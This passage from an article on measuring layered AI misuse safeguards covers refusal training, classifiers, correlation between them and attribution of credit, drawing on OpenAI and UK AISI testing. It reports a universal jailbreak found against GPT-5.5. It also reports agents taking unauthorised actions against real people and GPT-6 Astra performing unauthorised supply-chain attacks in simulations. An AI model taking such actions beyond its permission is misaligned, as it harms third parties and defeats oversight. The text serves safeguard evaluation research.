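| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The pipeline stops 92% of attacks, and a vendor might advertise that figure as the classifier's performance. The pipeline would stop 95% if the classifier and the model failed independently, but their failures have a correlation of about 0.17.

This table also tests the claim that the layers back each other up. If fine-tuning removed all of the model's refusals, the classifier would still catch 630 (79%) of the 800 attacks that the model used to refuse, and the other 170 would get through. If the classifier failed instead, the model would refuse 630 of the 750 attacks that the classifier used to catch, and the other 120 would get through.

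An input classifier actually blocks the 630 prompts, which the model would have refused. An output classifier would receive only refusals on those prompts, so the overlap predicts how many attacks it would stop if the model answered them.

### Conditions for the four-cell test

All the systems must receive the same prompts, as in a before-and-after comparison, so you can't measure the overlap with attacks that adapt to each system. The compliant model should answer nearly every attack, and a classifier that reads activations must work about equally well on both models.

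The test also needs enough attacks that get an answer from the refusing model. With 1,000 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of 75% runs from about 72% to 78%. The incremental detection rate of 60% is based on only the 200 attacks the model answered, so its interval is wider, from about 53% to 67%. If the model had answered only 20 attacks and the classifier had caught 12 of them, the interval would run from about 39% to 78%.

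The same design works with harmless prompts. Suppose a compliant model refuses none of 1,000 harmless prompts without the classifier, and the classifier blocks 20. The refusing model refuses 40 by itself, and the pipeline that combines it with the classifier refuses 55. The classifier has a false positive rate of 2%, but it adds only 15 refusals, because the refusing model would have refused 5 of the 20 blocked prompts anyway.

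In the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, unprotected Vicuna failed to answer 8 of 100 harmless prompts, and adding the guard model raised this to 26. The guard therefore accounts for about 18 of the 26 failures.

Anthropic's bug-bounty comparison lacked only one of the four cells, the helpful-only model with classifiers.

### Several classifiers in one pipeline

The four-cell design treats all the classifiers as one layer, so it can't show what each one contributes. Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025) similarly argue in *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* that comparing a model with and without its guardrails reveals little about what each guardrail contributes or how guardrails interact.

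Das Antar and colleagues propose a method for choosing the guardrails that bring a model's output closest to evidence representing expert knowledge. They demonstrate it on judging résumés and predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Their guardrails steer the model towards expert judgement rather than block harmful requests, but the problem of dividing credit is the same.

The credit a classifier gets can depend on the order in which the tester adds it. Suppose a pipeline has these attack success rates:

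| Classifiers in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Input classifier only | 8% |
| Output classifier only | 6% |
| Both | 4% |

The input classifier lowers the rate by 12 points if the tester adds it first, but by only 2 points if the output classifier is already there. The output classifier lowers the rate by 14 points if the tester adds it first and by 4 points if the tester adds it second.

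A tester could average each classifier's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. The input classifier would then get 7 points and the output classifier 9, which add up to the full reduction of 16. But an operator thinking of removing the input classifier to save money needs the 2-point figure, because that is how much the attack success rate would rise.

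The same applies to Anthropic's bug-bounty comparison. The output classifier lowered the attack success rate by only 1.5 points, but Anthropic added it after the input classifier. On its own, it might have lowered the rate by much more.

Testing every combination soon requires many runs. Three classifiers have eight possible combinations, so testing each with both a refusing and a compliant model takes 16 runs.

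### How OpenAI tests its model and classifiers

OpenAI tests the target model and its classifiers separately, and then together. In the jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attacked the model without its production safeguards. OpenAI says these tests measure only one layer and that the classifiers make it much harder to get harmful help. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to refuse those particular attacks.

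To test the classifiers, OpenAI built a set of difficult examples from live traffic, its own investigations and synthetic conversations. Biology specialists, cybersecurity specialists and OpenAI staff checked them. In the misuse monitor, fast classifiers first pick out conversations on sensitive subjects, and a reasoning model then decides whether to block a response. OpenAI tests both stages as one system, so the result includes harmful conversations that the classifiers miss. Because the examples are deliberately hard, the detection rate on live traffic may differ.

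OpenAI also trains Astra to respond safely to biology prompts separately from training its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This is sensible, but the safeguards may still fail on the same attacks. Karne's probes and text classifiers weren't part of Gemma's safety training, and they still caught fewer of the requests that Gemma answered. Measuring the correlation would require results for both the model and its classifiers on the same prompts.

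OpenAI's internal testers and four private organisations it engaged attacked the model and safeguards together. OpenAI told the outside testers which stage had blocked an attempt, so they could look for weaknesses in a particular stage. The outside testers found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits.

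OpenAI also checks whether a jailbreak makes the model worse at the task, since a prompt that gets past every safeguard may produce an answer too poor to use.

The attribution confound has a counterpart in capability tests, where a refusal lowers a model's score even if the model knows the answer. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of practical biology knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%. Counting every refusal or incomplete safe answer as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI treats the adjusted score as an upper limit, since Astra might have answered some of those questions wrongly. OpenAI also reports results from a helpful-only version for some of the most sensitive biology tests.

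### Access for outside testers

Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to test a commercial system's classifier and model separately. OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release version of Astra for capability tests, a helpful-only version, and two configurations with safeguards. The production classifiers were off during the capability tests. SecureBio therefore had much of the access that a four-cell test requires, but it used different questions to measure capability and refusal, so its published results can't be combined into a four-cell test.

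The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests capabilities and safeguards separately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks that took several turns. That result is about the safeguards, while AISI's capability tests show how much a successful attacker might gain.

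In a later exercise, AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability, according to OpenAI. AISI also gave the agents live internet access to make their working conditions closer to a human attacker's.

The exercise led to a security incident. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The disabled classifiers exist to prevent misuse by users, so the incident doesn't show that disabling them caused Sol's actions. But a tester who turns off a safeguard needs other ways to contain the model.

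AISI has also published guidance for developers, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which proposes five principles for rigorous evaluation that together form a step-by-step plan. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which introduces the guidance, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. This definition covers both refusal training and classifiers, so a developer could show that its safeguards work without showing which one stopped the attacks.

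AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* then gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer's safety case depends on the classifier catching attacks that the model fails to refuse, the evidence should come from tests on those attacks.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

Turning off the classifiers creates the opposite problem to the attribution confound, because readers may think a result for the model alone applies to the deployed service. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people's systems depend on.

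According to OpenAI, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

In describing this test, OpenAI doesn't say whether the cyber classifiers were on. If they were off, as in AISI's exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol, the 12% is the rate for the model alone, and the rate for the deployed service could be lower. To measure the difference, AISI would have to run the same simulation with and without the classifiers.
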